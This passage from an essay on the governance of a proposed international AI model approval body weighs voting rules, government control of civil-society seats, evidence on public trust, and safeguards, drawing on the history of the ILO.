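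Under chamber voting, governments that controlled the civil-society group would still need the labs' approval. Their Banzhaf score would rise from a third to a half, compared with 100 per cent under pooled voting. But chamber voting also makes deadlock more likely. A rule like the private security association's, which requires some support from each group, offers less protection against government control, since governments with the support of two groups might need only one or two votes from the third.

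### The argument that control defeats the purpose

A civil-society member's approval is evidence that a model is safe only if the member is more likely to refuse dangerous models than safe ones. Suppose that one in ten of the models that labs submit is dangerous, and that an independent member approves 95 per cent of the safe models and 20 per cent of the dangerous ones. That member's approval lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. A member who takes orders from a government that wants quick releases might approve 95 per cent of both kinds, in which case approval would leave the chance at 10 per cent.

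Now suppose the public cannot tell which of the two it has and thinks each equally likely. An approval then lowers the chance only to about 6 per cent. An honest member can therefore lose much credibility because people suspect government control, even if the government has never given an order.

However, criticism of the government from a member it controls would carry unusual weight. When a delegate from a state-run union criticises the state, for example, people have good reason to listen because the delegate took a risk by speaking.

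Government control can also mean that problems go unreported. Debre and Koliev studied the comments that unions and employers sent to the ILO's Committee of Experts between 1994 and 2023 about eight fundamental conventions. When an autocracy became harsher, the odds that its unions would complain about freedom of association or collective bargaining fell by about 40 per cent. In democracies that were becoming less democratic, where unions were also under pressure but could still ask for help, the odds of a union complaint under any of the eight conventions rose by about 27 per cent.

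The ITUC, the global union federation, did not noticeably make up for the silence of unions in the autocracies. Debre and Koliev had expected that it might, because international campaigners often speak for people who cannot safely speak for themselves. They could not determine whether governments had won the unions over, the unions had censored themselves, or governments had directly repressed them. Their figures also include unions with no delegate at the Conference, so they do not isolate the effect of a controlled seat. But the figures suggest that an oversight body could stop receiving warnings from the countries where people most need to give them.

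### Reasons to tolerate controlled seats

A body that excludes countries whose governments control their delegates may have no influence over those countries. Windmuller quotes a 1936 statement by the worker member of the ILO's Credentials Committee, who welcomed Soviet trade unionists as a step towards universal membership, "an important condition" for achieving the organisation's aims. The worker member also said that workers' delegations should represent independent organisations.

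The value of universal membership depends on the body's job. A body that passes on warnings about a dangerous model gains from every country that takes part, including dictatorships, but one that votes on whether a model is safe gains less from a member who cannot vote freely. A body can also reject a delegate without expelling the country, because the government can keep its own seats. The government may still walk out in protest, as Azerbaijan's did when the EITI suspended the country.

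The body can get the knowledge and commitments that state-linked delegates may bring without mislabelling their seats. A researcher at a state-backed lab could know far more about frontier models than most charities do, but the body could appoint that researcher as a technical adviser. A delegate who speaks for a ministry can promise that the ministry will act, but the ministry could make the same promise from its own seat.

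Some people would object to any official test of who is genuine. Harold Butler, the ILO's director, told the Governing Body in 1937 that it would be "extremely dangerous" to go behind the word "employer" and limit it to certain kinds. Butler was right about the danger, because a majority could use such a test to remove members it disliked. But the ILO's rule about the most representative organisations is already a test of some kind.

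An organisation can last a long time without everyone believing it, so the ILO's survival, the most familiar reply to this concern, does not show that its credibility was unharmed. The ILO could also tolerate some doubtful votes because its conventions are public texts that each state can read before deciding whether to ratify. By contrast, people would rely on an approval of a frontier model because they had not seen the evidence themselves, and a mistaken approval could do harm within days.

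### Do people trust a body more when other parties take part?

Most experiments on this question concern climate policy. *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports three of them. The international sample was recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Because participants chose to take part, they may differ from the wider public.

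In the first experiment, people chose five delegates to represent their country at a climate conference. Most picked a fairly even mix of officials and people from outside government. In the second, some people rated a delegation made up only of officials, while others rated one that also included an environmental charity, a scientific institution and a business association. They gave the two delegations almost the same ratings. Gampfer also found that people somewhat distrusted the business representatives but rated the charity, the scientists and the officials about equally.

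The third experiment told people that the delegation was about to change. Ratings of the negotiations' transparency, representation and effectiveness fell sharply when the organisers removed the outside groups, and rose substantially when they added them. People seem to notice a gain or loss of seats much more than the seats themselves. A new AI body might therefore lose only a little credibility by starting without civil society, but a lot by removing it later. A government that is tired of an awkward member then has a reason to take control of the seat quietly instead of abolishing it.

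An experiment in China makes that strategy look even more promising. Bernauer, Gampfer and Meng (2017) found that including civil-society organisations in climate policy-making, rather than excluding them, raised people's ratings of its transparency by 14 per cent and of how well it represented people by 24 per cent. Few such organisations in China are independent of the government. Participants may have imagined independent ones, or they may not have minded the connection. Either way, a government could gain some public trust by adding a seat that it controls, at least until people learn that it controls the seat.

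Seats are only one influence on trust. Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed roughly 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about the UN and the International Monetary Fund. Some first read a favourable statement, for example that the organisation met in public, that it gave all countries an equal say, or that its actions were effective. Each of the six statements affected people's confidence compared with those who read none, although fewer did when the subject was climate change. An AI body's success or failure at catching dangerous models might outweigh people's views of its membership.

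None of these experiments told people that a government controlled another party's seat, so they do not settle the question directly. Verhaegen, Ecker-Ehrhardt and Quack, in *The role of nonstate actors for the legitimacy of global governance institutions*, argue that researchers have not systematically studied whether people want nonstate actors to take part, or why. They expect the answer to depend on what people hope to get from them, such as expertise, representation or openness. If so, government control would matter less for a scientist there to check a calculation than for a union official there to represent workers. Researchers could cheaply test the effect of government control by telling half of a sample that charities elected the civil-society member of an AI body, telling the other half that the president chose the same person, and comparing how far each half trusts the body's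 approvals.

### A body backed by Washington

The labs' planned Standards Authority has no federal overseer, but the US government could still adopt it or return to something like Hassabis's original plan. On a purely American board, all the government members would answer to one president, so they would vote as a bloc far more reliably than the ILO's 187 governments do. Four such officials on the 12-member board described above would need just one more vote for a veto, which they might get from a lab with a large federal contract.

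Many Americans might accept a strong federal role, since American participants in Lundgren and Tallberg's study preferred government authority to self-regulation. Americans who distrust the president would have more reason to object if the president also chose the consumer representative, because they would lose the member most likely to speak for them.

The independence of that one seat would matter less abroad. When Hassabis published his plan in July, TechCentral, a South African site, wrote that it was unclear what would stop the new body from becoming an instrument of the Trump administration. It also pointed out that no African government would have a say in which models reached its market. Even a fully independent American charity on the board would not solve either problem, and the White House would still have its export controls. A South African or Brazilian regulator would probably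 gain more from seeing the test data or having its own expert in the room.

Labs would judge the body partly by what happened to the first lab that failed a test. If officials helped it fix the fault, others would have a reason to be candid. If the findings turned up a month later in a dispute over a military contract, labs would start to withhold information, however carefully the body had chosen its members.

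### A body that includes China

Suppose the 12-member board gave China one seat in each of its three groups. The Communist Party leads the official union federation, and Chinese labs depend on the government's permission to operate. American negotiators would probably assume that all three members would vote together, and would complain that China had three votes where other countries had one.

The voting rule could limit the damage. Under pooled voting with a threshold of eight, the three Chinese members would need two allies to block a decision. If each group decided separately by majority, China would have one vote in four in each group and could not control any of them. But if each group had to be unanimous, any one of the three could block any decision.

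Chinese negotiators could make similar complaints about American labs that need export licences and Pentagon contracts, and about charities that rely on the labs' shareholders. Neither government would be likely to accept the other's assurances, so the members could spend years arguing about one another's credentials.

The body could give national seats only to governments. International associations of labs and civil-society groups would then elect the other members regardless of nationality, as the ILO's employers and workers do for its Governing Body. This would make it harder for any government to place its own people. But Chinese candidates had to wait decades for a place in those ILO groups, and China might refuse to join a new body on the same terms.

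A body that only compared test results would need less trust in its members. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so testers in other countries can download one and repeat a Chinese test. The leading American labs mostly keep theirs closed, which would make American results harder to check. Countries that disagreed about whether a model was safe enough might still agree on how often it helped someone write malicious code.

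### Safeguards

A credentials review works best when the reviewers, unlike governments at the ILO, have no delegates of their own to protect. An AI body could leave the decision to a small tribunal, perhaps of retired judges, serving a single term and deciding by simple majority. They would need to examine the organisation as well as the nomination, by asking who elected its leaders, who pays for it and who could dismiss the delegate. They should also be free to reconsider a failed challenge, which the ILO's 1932 rule made difficult.

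An AI body could also avoid a feud like the one between the ILO's employers and workers by letting labs and civil-society groups each decide disputes about their own members, so that neither has to trade favours with the other. However, established groups might use this power to keep newcomers out.

Seats are harder for governments to control when a wide constituency elects their holders, as on the ILO's Governing Body. To be sure of choosing the workers' members there, governments would need to control at least 94 of the 187 worker delegates. But outsiders might not notice this protection weakening until it had nearly gone.

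Independent funding protects the body's staff and investigations but not its seats. A law could set a fee on frontier labs for several years at a time, so that neither a lab nor a president could cut it after an unwelcome report. An international body without the power to tax could limit each country's share of the budget and keep a reserve large enough to cover its biggest contributor's share for a year. Such a reserve would have helped the ILO in 1977, when it lost a quarter of its budget.

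The right to publish a dissent helps most when a majority, or a government, wants to suppress a finding. A published dissent could also change people's minds. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) reports an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Statements by national governments and civil-society organisations affected people's views of an international body's legitimacy more than the body's own statements did. A consumer group that publicly disputed an approval could therefore seriously damage the approval's credibility, which would give the other members a reason to take the group seriously before the decision. Governments could use the same influence to discredit an honest body. The right would need an exception for details that would help an attacker, and someone other than the government concerned should decide what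 it covers.

Publishing every member's votes would also help outsiders look for control, as Koenig-Archibugi could with the ILO's records, but they might need many votes to tell a controlled delegate from an independent one. An independent delegate who would agree with their government 80 per cent of the time still has about an 11 per cent chance of agreeing ten times in a row, and about a 1 per cent chance of doing so 20 times. A small board might take years to hold 20 contested votes, and a controlled delegate could spoil the test by voting against the government whenever the result was already certain.
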